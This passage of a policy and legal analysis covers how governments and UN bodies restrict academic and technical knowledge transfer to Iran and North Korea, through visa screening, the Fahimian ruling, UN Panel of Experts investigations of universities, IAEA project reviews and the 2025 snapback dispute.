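| Time | About 30 working days, longer for complex cases | Up to thirteen weeks | No fixed time for the visa; normally up to 90 days for a license |
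| After a refusal | He can ask the same office for an appeal, or reapply after 90 days | Objection within six weeks, then the courts | Courts seldom review the visa decision |

He would probably get through all three, since his record and the job waiting for him both suggest he will work in hospitals. He might still miss the start of term.

### Fahimian and the knowledge not yet acquired

The Dutch cases concerned a general rule, but in *Fahimian v Germany* the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a single refusal. Sahar Fahimian, an Iranian, held a master's degree in information technology from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The EU had sanctioned the university for its extensive cooperation with the Iranian government, including in the military field, according to the court (2017). In 2012 a research center at the Technical University of Darmstadt awarded her a doctoral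 scholarship. DW reported that her topics ranged from mobile security, including detecting intrusions on smartphones, to security protocols.

The German embassy in Tehran refused her a visa. Germany feared that someone might misuse her knowledge in Iran, for instance to collect confidential information or carry out internal repression, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. She objected without success and sued in the administrative court in Berlin, which asked the EU court how to interpret the directive on foreign students. The directive required member states to admit students who met its conditions, one of which was that the state did not regard them as a threat to public security. The EU court had to decide whether a state could base such a finding on what a student might learn and how others might later use it.

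On 4 April 2017 the Grand Chamber of the court ruled that officials may refuse someone with a degree from a sanctioned university who plans research in a sensitive field, if the information they have gives reason to fear that the knowledge will later be used for purposes contrary to public security. Officials have wide discretion because they have to make a complex prediction. A court may check only whether they made an obvious error and whether their decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis, but officials must give proper reasons. The case then went back to the judges in Berlin, who had to apply this test.

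Germany did not have to change its rules. The EU has since replaced the directive, and the new one still lets states exclude people they consider a threat to public security.

The judgment gives governments considerable discretion, but it is not a ruling on the ban on teaching Iranians. That ban covers only nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, so it would hardly have applied to Fahimian, whose subject was computer security. Germany did not base its case on a risk that she would help to build a bomb or missile. Her case shows that an EU state can use ordinary immigration law to keep out a doctoral student, even in fields that the Security Council never mentioned.

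The ruling in Fahimian's case does not conflict with the Dutch judgments either, because officials had to point to a particular university and project, not just her nationality. The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds, since Sharif is among Iran's best technical universities and refusing its graduates sensitive research places would exclude many of the country's strongest engineers. Cenevska, an EU law scholar who used the case to study how sanctions on a state burden individuals, thought such effects could breach fundamental rights. The duty to give reasons offers some protection, provided that national judges require reasons specific to the applicant and do not accept a reference to her university alone.

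### Punishing a passport, or closing a recruitment route

Critics say these rules punish individuals for what their government does, and the Dutch figures partly support that objection. Officials who looked for links to Iran's missile program among people in the most sensitive fields found a possible risk in about one in 75. A rule that excluded a whole nationality would have turned away many harmless people for each risky one. The rules can also harm people who are not refused. The Dutch appeal court accepted that stigma alone had damaged three careers.

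Governments reply that weapons programs have no universities of their own and recruit from ordinary ones. The best-known example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who studied in Delft and took a doctorate in Leuven before joining a Dutch company that worked for Urenco. He later took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and built up its enrichment program. He and the Iraqi biologist Rihab Taha both looked like any other foreign student when they arrived. Because nobody can undo a transfer of knowledge, officials have to act before there is any proof.

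The Khan case supports screening, but not by nationality. In the 1960s no government would have put Pakistan on a list of dangerous countries, and a background check on Khan as a student would probably have found nothing. He took the most damaging information from a workplace, years after his first degree. A rule like the American one on deemed exports, which applies when a person is about to see controlled technology, would have addressed this risk better than a check at admission. Similarly, the consultants who evaluated the Dutch task force in 2021 found that it worked well and had reduced risks, but recommended that it concentrate on university staff.

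Nationality is a better guide to risk for North Koreans than for Iranians. A North Korean can hardly study abroad without the state's permission, and 38 North, drawing on the UN Panel of Experts, reports that the government orders its scholars and students overseas to send reports home. Many Iranians go abroad on their own initiative, some to get away from their government. The Security Council imposed a binding ban on teaching North Koreans but only advised against teaching Iranians, which fits this difference but does not help North Korean refugees.

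Treating everyone alike creates a different problem, because many more people have to be screened. In 2025 the Dutch government published a bill to screen anyone, whatever their origin, who would get access to sensitive knowledge in fields such as quantum technology, microchips, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. In its response, TU Delft estimated that it would have to screen about 1,500 staff and 2,000 master's students every year, several times as many people as the task force screened nationwide in its first two years. Dutch universities accepted that screening could be useful in principle, but in a joint response on internetconsultatie.nl they called this bill unworkable and disproportionate. In June 2026 ministers were still reporting to parliament on its progress.

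Britain avoids that burden by exempting its allies, but this means treating applicants differently by nationality. The stigma is weaker than it was under the old Dutch rules because British officials do not single out Iranians. Still, a court that applied the Dutch test might ask why a second passport from Canada makes an Iranian safe enough to skip the check. The government would probably answer that officials cannot investigate every American and German who wants a doctorate. That administrative reason is real, but it is not a strong justification to applicants who still have to be checked.

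Screening plausibly harms research, but the effect is poorly measured. Chamberlain passed on reports from the Russell Group, which represents large British research universities, that slow clearance had led researchers to go to other countries and companies to leave joint projects, but she gave no totals. Academic freedom suffers less visibly when a supervisor gives a student a duller project because it needs no certificate. Governments, for their part, cannot easily show what screening has prevented, because there is no evidence of what an engineer would have done with training he never received. They could at least publish the number of refusals by country and field, and how many of them applicants overturned.

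## Monitoring and enforcement of the North Korea measures

A government that screens foreign applicants may know little about its scientists' work with North Korean colleagues, and other governments know even less. Until 2024, the Security Council relied on its Panel of Experts to investigate such work. The Panel examined a few training centers and research institutes in 2015 and 2016, and by early 2020 it had opened a wider investigation of joint research. Most of its findings led to a denial or no answer, though a handful led to a canceled course place or a suspended membership.

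### How the Panel found its cases

The Panel of Experts' usual methods were suited to investigating trade in goods. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) reported that Kang Mun Kil, a North Korean under UN sanctions, had bought pressure transducers, instruments with uses in nuclear programs, from a Shanghai company in 2013 and 2016. After a member state supplied documents, the Panel asked China for customs papers, catalogs, immigration records and financial details. China replied that the company had never exported anything, but said that the bank account of Kang's Hong Kong firms was now closed and that he had left the country. The facts remained in dispute, but outsiders could at least check a company, an account and a type of instrument.

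Joint research leaves fewer traces, mainly publications. The UN Panel of Experts (2020) started from reports by scientific institutes and think tanks. Member states had also told it that North Korea wanted to learn about advanced composite materials, aerospace and rocket technology, precision machining, and solar, wind and other clean energy. The interest in clean energy suggests that some of what the country seeks abroad has a plausible civilian use. The Panel noted that know-how for running plants and laboratories matters as well as blueprints. Published papers convey little of that know-how.

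Investigators used these leads to look for North Koreans who had published with foreign co-authors. Scientists normally state their university on a paper, and many register with ORCID, which gives each author a permanent number. The number helps distinguish between authors, since many Koreans share the same few surnames and the English spellings vary. The investigators also used state media and the universities' own lists of foreign partners. They compared the subject of the work with the resolutions and wrote to the foreign institution or its government. They then published their findings, often with the reply in an annex.

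The Panel used think-tank reports as its starting point, and think tanks later cited the Panel, so their findings are less independent than they look.

The Panel aimed to adopt its reports by consensus. Its members included a Russian and a Chinese expert, and disagreements sometimes appeared in footnotes. In 2019, for example, two unnamed members recorded that they saw too little evidence for a claim about North Korean cash couriers in Iran. Hackers repeatedly attacked the Panel, which said the attacks hampered its reporting.

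Knowledge transfer was a small part of the UN Panel of Experts' work. Its March 2022 report runs to 423 pages with annexes, mostly about missiles, ships, oil and money, and four paragraphs cover universities. Governments' own reports only partly made up for this. According to the Panel, 114 states had reported on how they were implementing resolution 2270 by the end of January 2020, leaving 79 UN members that had never done so.

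### Three institutions that acted

The Panel made its fullest argument about teaching in the case of the Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia and the Pacific, a UN-affiliated institute in Dehradun, India. The institute offers nine-month postgraduate diplomas in subjects such as remote sensing, satellite communications and satellite navigation. The Panel found that more than 30 North Koreans had trained there since their country joined in 1996 (United Nations, 2016). One was Paek Chang-Ho, who took the satellite communications course in 1999–2000. The UN later sanctioned him for his role in a rocket launch in December 2012.

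The Centre told the Panel that it diligently took the UN sanctions list into account when selecting students. The list is a poor check for teaching because the Council's rule on teaching applies whether or not a student is listed. Paek, for example, was not on any such list in 1999.

The investigators read the syllabi and found that the course on space and atmospheric science covered launch vehicles, attitude control (keeping a craft pointed in the right direction) and telemetry (the radio data a rocket sends back in flight). The navigation course covered satellite receivers and integrated navigation, at a time when North Korea was trying to make its missiles more accurate with satellite guidance. The Panel noted that the missile control list included equipment related to these topics, such as star sensors, which determine a craft's orientation from the stars.

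India answered that the topics were general and basic, that the course material was openly available, and that a short course could not make anyone an expert. The Panel replied in a footnote that specialized teaching can include general principles and open-source material. The Panel had the better argument on the wording, because the teaching rule has no exclusion for published information. But India's point about depth has some merit, because the word "specialized" must exclude some teaching, and the Panel did not explain how basic a course must be to fall outside the rule.

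In early 2016 the Council still only called upon states to prevent such teaching, so the Panel concluded that taking part in the two courses was a prohibited missile-related activity. It recalled that North Korea had to suspend all such activities. That finding describes a breach by North Korea more clearly than one by India. Weeks later the Council made the teaching ban binding and included geospatial navigation and aerospace engineering among the banned subjects. The Panel's work in Dehradun may have influenced that list, though none of its drafters has said so publicly.

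The Centre canceled the places of four North Koreans who were due to start in August 2015. One, who was to take the navigation course, worked for North Korea's space agency, the National Aerospace Development Administration. The Panel did not give the Centre's reasons. Two other North Koreans, one from the same agency, were still studying there when the Panel wrote its report. After Al Jazeera publicized the findings, India's foreign ministry called the reports "baseless and without any merit" and insisted that India knew its obligations under the UN Charter, according to The Hindu's *India rejects charge on institute's ties with North Korea*.

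The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, told the Panel that it had had no North Korean staff or researchers since 31 March 2015 and had suspended North Korea's membership until the country could meet its obligations to the institute. The Panel found this consistent with the resolutions. However, the suspension is weak evidence that the sanctions worked, because the institute's stated reason concerned North Korea's duties as a member, which might mean something as ordinary as unpaid dues.

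The Panel also found that North Korea's representative on the institute's governing committee was Ri Je-Son, who later became the country's minister of atomic energy industry. The UN had sanctioned him in July 2009. Two diplomats from the North Korean embassy in Moscow attended ten of the committee's sessions on his behalf between March 2010 and March 2015. The institute listed him as "Li Je Sen", a spelling missing from the UN sanctions list, so a search of the list for that name could easily have missed him. The Panel recommended adding the spelling.

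The International Astronautical Federation, a worldwide association of space organizations, responded most quickly. Its general assembly admitted the North Korean space agency on 12 October 2015 and revoked the decision four days later, based on information from the Panel. North Korean state media had announced the admission the day before.

In all three cases, someone had clear authority to withdraw a place or membership and could do so without admitting that a rule had been broken. The North Koreans involved also had visible links to the nuclear or rocket program. Both conditions are uncommon in university research, where two professors can work together without asking any particular person for permission.

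### Universities and the wording of their replies

By 2021, the Panel was examining ordinary universities. One member state had sent the UN Panel of Experts (2021) information on 161 cases of joint research, study or publication with North Korean scholars since 2017, on topics that "may include" prohibited technology. This is the largest figure in the Panel's work on universities, but also one of the least reliable, because a single government chose the cases and the Panel did not report how many it had confirmed.

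The Panel also wrote to 37 foreign institutions that Kim Il Sung University had named as "sister universities". Nine replied that they had no exchanges with it, and the other 28 had not answered when the Panel finished its report. The list included past as well as current partners, so both it and the nine replies may be accurate. The Panel reported no violation based on those replies.

It also recommended that states check both the subjects and the sponsors of academic exchanges. A university that checks only the subject could approve a volcanology project that its government should have cleared first.

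A year later, the UN Panel of Experts (2022) identified 16 joint studies by North Korean institutions and Chinese universities, published between 2017 and 2019. It also named at least seven North Korean scientists who appeared to hold positions at universities in both countries, four of them with ORCID numbers.

A double affiliation is useful evidence but can mean several things. A doctoral student who lists both a home university in Pyongyang and a host university in China is probably being taught there, which may violate the teaching ban. A visiting professor is more likely to be collaborating with peers. An author may also have gone home and not updated an online profile. The Panel asked China what the studies were and whether they were continuing.

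China replied that its investigation had found "no prohibited academic exchanges or scientific collaborations". It was denying only that the work was prohibited, not that the papers existed or that the scientists had worked together. A paper on advanced materials, for example, could have been lawful if the partners had finished the work before the suspension began, or if China had obtained the sanctions committee's approval or notified it, though the committee's reports for 2018 and 2021 mention neither. China may have had a good answer in each case, but it did not give one in its reply.

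In its next report, the UN Panel of Experts (2022) turned to Pyongyang University of Science and Technology, where many of the teachers are foreigners. It wrote to seven foreign universities and research institutes that had taken the university's students since 2016 for master's degrees, doctorates or joint study. The replies covered five of them:

- At a British university, two doctoral students were due to finish in 2023–2024, and their work fell "within the provisions of medical research".
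- At a Swedish university, two students had completed doctorates in life science in 2019 and 2020.
- For two Chinese universities and a Chinese research institute, China stated that it exercised "strict control over the courses" its North Korean students took and kept them away from sensitive areas.

The British reply is the most convincing, because the suspension does not cover medical exchanges and medical research is far from the subjects listed under the teaching ban. The Swedish case is probably harmless too, but its legal position is less clear because life science is broader than medicine. Unless the research counted as a medical exchange, Sweden probably had to clear it and notify the committee. The Panel did not report whether Sweden had done so. China's reply addressed course content, which is relevant to the teaching ban, but not sponsorship or notification.

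The Panel had also begun to look into foreign scientists who lectured at the Pyongyang university. A European who taught advanced engineering there could put a European state in breach of the sanctions. The September 2022 account of the university covered only students who went abroad.

A member state told the Panel that military organizations and departments in charge of science, technology and the economy order North Korean students abroad to send information home. If so, a student in a permitted subject could still pass on material from a database or a neighboring laboratory. The Panel had raised the same concern about access to scientific databases in its previous report. The teaching ban and the suspension do not address this well, because they apply to what the host teaches or shares, not to what a visitor collects.

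Malaysia's reply about Kim Chaek University of Technology was also narrowly worded. The Panel had asked about possible technical exchanges between the university and two companies in Kuala Lumpur, apparently fronts for Glocom, a North Korean supplier of military radios. Malaysia said it had no information on any exchange related to the North Korean nuclear program. Military radios are not normally part of a nuclear program, so the reply did not fully settle the matter. The companies had stopped operating in 2011 and 2014, before the cooperation suspension began, though the 2006 ban on technical assistance for listed items was already in force.

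Knowledge also left North Korea. The UN Panel of Experts reported a member state's claim that the country had resumed cooperation with Iran on long-range missiles, including shipments of critical parts, the most recent in 2020. Iran replied that the Panel might have used "false information and fabricated data". A year earlier, another state had told the Panel that North Korea was selling help with artillery rockets. If the claim about Iran was correct, that cooperation probably did more for missile development than any of the joint papers, but the Panel had to rely on intelligence that outsiders could not check.

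The table sets out how each inquiry stood in the Panel's reports.

| Finding | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the space center in India | The courses were basic and the material public | Center canceled four places; two students were still there |
| Membership of the Dubna institute | Institute confirmed the suspension | No North Koreans affiliated after March 2015 |
| Space agency's admission to the astronautical federation | Federation accepted the Panel's information | Admission revoked within four days |
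| 161 cases from one member state | None reported in the 2021 account | Panel was still considering them |
| 37 "sister universities" | Nine denied any exchange | Panel reported no violation by the nine |
| 16 joint papers with Chinese universities | China denied any prohibited exchange | No change reported |
| Seven hosts of students from Pyongyang University of Science and Technology | Answers covered five | British research continued; Swedish students had already finished |
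| Kim Chaek University and two Malaysian companies | Malaysia had no information on nuclear-related exchange | Companies had already closed |

The Panel did not report a fine or a prosecution in any of these cases. It could recommend that the committee sanction a person or company, but a university that took part in a doubtful project mainly risked being named in an annex. That risk probably matters to a British or Swedish university, which has a reputation to protect. It is likely to matter less where the government has already declared that nothing improper took place.

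### What counts of joint papers can show

While the Panel looked for particular cases, academic researchers have tried to measure the whole field. For *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018), Pollack and LaFoy worked with colleagues at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California to collect 1,304 papers that North Korean and foreign scientists had written together between 1958 and April 2018. About 95 percent were in the natural sciences, engineering, computer science or mathematics. China was the most common partner country, with Germany a distant second.

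Pollack and LaFoy singled out at least 100 papers, about 8 percent of the total, for a closer look. Each has identifiable significance for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. This category, which includes biology and cybersecurity, is much wider than the teaching ban or the test for exempting cooperation, so the figure of 100 is not a count of violations. Pollack and LaFoy claimed only that some of the activities "may be contrary" to UN or national sanctions.

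Michigan Public's *Open Scientific Collaboration May Be Helping North Korea Cheat Nuclear Sanctions* (2018) reports that a small fraction of the papers with Chinese scientists also included scientists of other nationalities. If such a paper was written after November 2016, the third country may have had its own duty to suspend the cooperation, even if its scientist dealt mainly with the Chinese partner.

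Pollack and LaFoy listed fifteen fields of actual or potential concern, with the years of the papers in each. The next table groups the fields by the year of the latest such paper.

| Last papers | Fields | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Uranium purification; cable insulation for nuclear power plants; materials with a potential nuclear use; carbon composites; satellite images and remote sensing; cybersecurity | Romania, China, United States |
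| 2016 | Mathematical modeling for space or missiles; special heavy vehicles; precision machine tools; optical tracking; satellite positioning; lasers and related optics | China, Germany |
| 2017 or 2018 | Damping of vibration for space or missiles; other materials science; biology with possible military uses | China, Australia |

In six of the fifteen fields, the last listed papers date from 2016, the year of resolutions 2270 and 2321. The evidence is too limited to conclude that the resolutions caused this. The data end 17 months after the suspension, and in a field that produced a paper every year or two, a gap of that length could be due to chance. The list also gives only the range of years for each field, not the number of papers, so a field might have been declining since 2013.

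Counting papers by publication year can also misdate the cooperation behind them. A Chinese and a North Korean engineer might finish their experiments in the spring of 2016, submit a paper in October, revise it in February and see it printed in June 2017. The count would treat this as cooperation after the suspension, although only the revision took place after it. Such a lag could explain many papers from 2017, but it is less likely to explain papers from 2019, such as some of those in the Panel's group of 16.

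Papers that predate the suspension may have broken the 2006 ban on technical assistance. Only one of the fifteen fields, the Romanian work on uranium purification from 1991–92, ended before that ban, so Pollack and LaFoy based their legal argument on the ban. But to prove a breach, an investigator would have to connect a paper to a specific listed machine or material. The suspension removes this requirement for work after November 2016.

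A sound comparison of the years before and after 2016 would count papers by submission date, leave out medicine, and check whether North Koreans were also publishing less on their own. The last check matters because their output in international journals rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, from a very low base. Only about three years after the suspension would be useful, because North Korea closed its borders against COVID-19 in 2020 and almost nobody could travel in either direction. A fall in joint papers after that date is very weak evidence of the sanctions' effect.

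*Assessing Intangible Technology Transfer in North Korea's Nuclear International Collaboration Networks* covers a longer period, using several thousand journal articles in nuclear-related fields from about fifty years. Such a study maps each author, institution or country as a point and each joint article as a line connecting them, then tracks how the pattern changes. The main finding for sanctions is that North Korea changed where it looked for partners as politics and sanctions changed. This suggests that restrictions in one group of countries may partly move cooperation elsewhere instead of ending it. The shift from Romania in the early 1990s to China later on fits this, though the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe would explain it at least as well as any sanction.

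Baxter, Hastings and colleagues (2022) studied articles in North Korea's own scientific journals from the start of the nuclear program until 2018 and found that research networks inside the country became denser. Density is normally the share of possible pairs of researchers who have worked together. Twenty scientists form 190 possible pairs, so the density is 0.1 if 19 pairs have published together and 0.3 if 57 have. In a denser network, what one scientist learns can reach the others in fewer steps.

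Baxter and colleagues inferred that North Korea had become better at passing on knowledge and had consolidated its nuclear research community. If they are right, a single well-trained returnee can now do more for the program than one could twenty years ago, but the program also depends less on having one. Their articles do not show where the knowledge came from. Isolation might have contributed to these changes, since scientists who cannot find partners abroad have more reason to work with each other.

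All these studies depend on what researchers choose to publish and what databases include. Teams that design warheads do not publish their results in journals. Partners who fear trouble can keep working together but publish separately, so a drop in the number of joint papers could reflect either deterrence or concealment. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) acknowledged that its database omitted domestic journals, such as Kim Il Sung University's, and that its search terms might miss relevant work. Studies of this kind can also overstate the transfer of knowledge, because a North Korean author may have learned nothing new from work on a paper with an alarming title.

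Counts of papers are best used to decide which projects to examine more closely. Determining whether a project was lawful requires knowing when the work took place, who paid for it, what the partners shared besides the published text, and whether a government had approved it. For fifteen years, the Panel was the body that could ask these questions with the Security Council's backing.

### Monitoring after the Russian veto

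The Security Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. Russia did so on 28 March 2024, while thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to start reviewing the sanctions themselves every year. The mandate expired on 30 April. The Panel had published one report a year until 2016 and two a year from 2017. The Japanese export-control center CISTEC (2024) noted that the report published on 7 March was in effect the last. In that report, the Panel was still dealing with cases involving Russia, Mexico and Sweden.

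The 1718 Committee can still decide on exemptions, but it no longer has investigators of its own.

In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). China and Russia are not members, which makes it easier to agree on a text because no member is likely to defend either country. But the team has no UN mandate. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the Panel, and China at least replied to the Panel's letters about universities. The Council has made no such request for the MSMT, and China can dismiss the team as a group of its rivals.

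The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team found that Russia had trained North Korean soldiers for the war against Ukraine and had shared data on how North Korean ballistic missiles performed there, which had helped improve the missiles' guidance. Training soldiers falls mainly under the arms embargo, while sharing missile data is closer to what the 2006 ban on technical assistance prohibits. Engineers can learn from data on how far a missile missed, and under what conditions, what no university course could teach them. The second report, in October 2025, covered cyberattacks and North Korean IT workers abroad.

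Neither report was mainly about universities, which is understandable because troops and missiles in an active war are more urgent than a paper on composite materials. As a result, the Panel's unfinished work on joint research has had less attention since 2024. For China, the 16 papers from 2017 to 2019 and the two replies of 2022 remain the most specific evidence from UN investigators, but they are too old to show how much cooperation takes place today. Anyone can still search journals for new joint papers, but a search cannot show whether Beijing has cleared a project.

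Russia's ties are easier to document because its leaders have announced them. In September 2023, a reporter at the Vostochny spaceport asked President Vladimir Putin whether Russia would help North Korea build satellites, and he answered that this was why they had come there. In May 2024, North Korea tried to launch a satellite using a new engine that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene. The launch failed, but South Korean officials and outside analysts suspected Russian help because the technology had changed so suddenly. This evidence does not prove that Russian engineers took part.

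In 2015, a nuclear research institute in Russia suspended North Korea's membership. In June 2024, Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in which they promised to develop scientific exchanges and joint research in fields including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy, artificial intelligence and information technology.

Promising scientific cooperation in a treaty does not in itself breach the suspension, and Russia could approve a harmless biology project on its own. It would still need the committee's approval for projects in nuclear science and aerospace, and the United States could block each request.

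## Iran: the restrictions from 2006 to their disputed return in 2025

Paragraph 16 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* limited the technical cooperation that the IAEA could give Iran. The IAEA had to apply this restriction to its own projects, whereas investigators of the North Korea sanctions depended on what governments chose to tell them about their universities. The IAEA then recorded a decision and a reason for every project.

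### The IAEA reviews its own projects

Through its Technical Cooperation Programme, the IAEA gives countries training, expert advice and equipment for peaceful uses of nuclear science. Early in 2007 Iran took part, or could have taken part, in 55 projects: 15 national, 34 regional and six interregional. The staff took seven weeks to check them all against the resolution. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) reports the results.

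A project could continue only if it served food, agriculture, medicine, safety or another humanitarian purpose, or if it was needed for light-water reactors such as the one at Bushehr. No part of it could relate to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. The staff read "safety" broadly, as anything that may directly help protect people and the environment from radiation, including reactor safety. If a project had mixed purposes, they would judge each activity when Iran requested it.

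| Decision | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Radioactive drugs for cancer, tests for foot-and-mouth disease, safe start-up of the Bushehr reactor, training for the nuclear regulator |
| Judge each activity separately | 12 | General training in nuclear science, repair of nuclear instruments, radiation treatment of advanced materials |
| Stop | 10 | Planning of future nuclear power, a new nuclear technology center, radiation treatment of cable insulation |

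Five of the ten were about management and strategy, three about the future development of nuclear power, one about organizing the new center and one about industry. The staff stopped them because none of these purposes was on the Council's list, and did not record helping enrichment as the reason for stopping any of them. The request that worried governments most was for help with the heavy-water reactor at Arak. Kerr reported that the agency's board declined to approve it in November 2006, a month before the resolution.

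The immediate effect on training was small. The staff put three fellowships, one place on a training course, and fifteen purchases and shipments on hold while they waited for the board's decision. The twelve mixed projects mattered more in the long run because they included most of the general training. An Iranian could still attend a course on irradiating food, for example, but the staff excluded training on composite materials because of their dual uses. Two of the mixed projects were entirely about safety, but the staff excluded anything on heavy-water plants.

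The board approved the cuts on 8 March 2007. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) put the number of suspended projects at 22, combining the twelve mixed projects with the ten that stopped outright. DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) separated the two groups and reported Iran's view that the cuts would not affect its enrichment work, which was probably right given what the agency had stopped.

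The IAEA also helps scientists outside this program, for instance through joint research projects by institutes in several countries. Its staff concluded that the list of permitted purposes did not apply to this help, which only had to comply with the general ban on assistance related to prohibited items. An industrial project that was barred under the program could therefore be allowed outside it. The *EU Statement on IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's Report on Technical Cooperation* encouraged the agency to provide information on all its assistance to Iran, including assistance outside the program.

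Figures from the first months fit this difference. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2007), 6 of 11 requests under the program went ahead between March and August 2007, compared with 24 of 27 requests to take part in other assistance. The numbers are small, and the committee did not describe the requests.

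The review shows that officials can screen knowledge quickly when one office knows the content of every project and has a list of permitted purposes, but a university considering an Iranian applicant usually has neither.

### What the Iran Panel found

Governments had to report on how they carried out the sanctions, including the restrictions on teaching. By the end of 2007 the committee had received 88 reports under resolution 1737, and most of the reporting states said that their existing laws already covered the relevant paragraphs. Reporting did not improve after the Council tightened the sanctions in resolution 1929 (2010). Three years later, more than half of UN members had not reported under that resolution, and many of the states that did report gave little detail.

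In the same resolution, the Council created a Panel of Experts for Iran, with up to eight members, which reported every year from 2011 to 2015. It found almost nothing about training or expert help. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012) covered four incidents, three involving arms and one a satellite launch. The UN Panel of Experts (2013) worked from six reports by states, four on the purchase of goods, one on arms and one on missile launches. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) listed thirty investigations of dual-use items, all of them about goods. None of these cases concerned a course, a fellowship or a visiting expert.

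The absence of cases is weak evidence that no such help took place. The Panel mostly investigated what states reported, and states reported goods that their customs officers had seized. Paragraph 17 of resolution 1737, the clause on teaching, was only advisory, so a state that admitted an Iranian to a sensitive course had no violation to report. By the Panel's last year, even reports about goods had become scarce. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) thought that Iran might have reduced its prohibited activities, or that governments might have held back reports to protect the nuclear negotiations.

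The Panel's information about teaching came from conversations with officials. In 2013 several states told it they found it hard to monitor Iranians who sought advanced training in sensitive subjects, and that some universities were reluctant to compromise their independence by helping. One state blocked all access to courses in science or engineering, which went far beyond what the Council had asked for. Another encouraged universities to set up their own compliance programs.

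In 2014 a state with no policy on access to sensitive subjects reported a large increase in applications from Iranian students, after years of almost none. Students whom other countries had turned away may have been applying there instead, but falling exchange rates, tuition fees or a new scholarship could also explain the increase. The Panel did not give the number of applicants or their subjects.

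Two of the cases about goods came close to being transfers of knowledge. In one, a Spanish company exported seven electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks, to an alleged front company in Turkey. The intended user was an Iranian maker of turbine blades. The machines controlled only one rotating axis, which kept them off the control list, but the company said software could raise this to three. A supplier could therefore have exported an unlisted machine and later sent software that made it a listed one. In the other case, a state intercepted electromagnetic equipment and software shipped from Poland. The manufacturer identified the user as the electrical engineering school of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran.

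The Panel also looked for North Korean help with Iran's missiles. Iranian officials had reportedly attended North Korean launches, and some experts believed that North Korea provided scientific support, but as of 2013 the Panel had seen no evidence of specific technical cooperation.

### Danilenko and the physics of explosions

The best-known case of foreign teaching in Iran's nuclear program predates the sanctions. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, after working for much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons program. The Washington Post and the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet weapons laboratory in the Urals.

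Danilenko's declared job in Iran was to help make nanodiamonds, which are used in polishing and lubricants. Manufacturers set off explosives in a closed chamber, where the pressure turns some of the carbon into diamond. He also lectured on the physics of explosions. In an implosion bomb, explosives around a core must go off at many points at almost the same instant, so that the shock wave squeezes the core evenly. An engineer who can time and measure a detonation for diamonds has some of the skills needed to test such a system.

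The IAEA saw strong indications that the expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and the instruments for observing it. Danilenko denied helping to build a bomb and said he was not a nuclear physicist. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, thought the agency had overstated the evidence. It is well established that Danilenko taught in Iran, but outsiders can't check how much his teaching contributed to weapons work.

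Paragraph 17 might not have covered this kind of help, even though a teaching clause is meant to prevent it. Iran's clause covers only subjects linked to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or delivery systems, and explosives that compress a bomb's core don't obviously belong to any of these. The ban on technical assistance fits better, at least from 2010, because the dual-use list includes systems that detonate explosives at several points.

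Even a better-worded clause would have depended on someone noticing the teaching. Danilenko taught in Iran, so under the clause only his country of nationality could have been asked to stop him. Its officials would have seen a retired specialist with a contract for industrial diamonds, and the lectures did not cross a border in any form that customs could inspect.

### Lapse and snapback

The sanctions resolutions ended on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The Council kept some narrower controls in resolution 2231, with different end dates, but none on teaching. States needed the Council's advance approval to provide assistance related to listed nuclear or missile items. This requirement expired for missile items in October 2023.

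| Period | Teaching clause | Assistance with listed nuclear items | Assistance with missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to January 2016 | Advisory | Banned, with exemptions | Banned; more widely from 2010 |
| January 2016 to October 2023 | None | Needed Council approval | Needed Council approval |
| October 2023 to September 2025 | None | Needed Council approval | None |
| Since 28 September 2025, if snapback is valid | Advisory | Banned, with exemptions | Banned |

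France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025 by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep the agreement. Under resolution 2231, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to prevent it. A resolution to prevent their return won only four votes on 19 September, and an attempt by Russia and China to delay it by six months failed a week later.

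The three European governments, the European Union and the United States treat the old resolutions as in force, and the UN Secretariat has put the sanctions list back on its website. Iran, Russia and China argue that the Europeans had broken their promises under the agreement and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notification had no effect. They maintain that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that no UN sanctions on Iran remain.

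The text of resolution 2231 favors the Europeans. To bring sanctions back, a participant in the agreement must notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance, but that participant's own compliance is not a condition. The United States failed with the same procedure in 2020 largely because it had left the agreement two years earlier, whereas the three European states had stayed in. The argument about the dispute procedure is stronger, but the Europeans had started that procedure in 2020, and the two sides disagree on whether they completed it.

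The dispute was still open in late 2026, and the Council can hardly settle it because both sides have vetoes. The committee formally returned with resolution 1737, but it works by consensus, so Russia or China can block its decisions.

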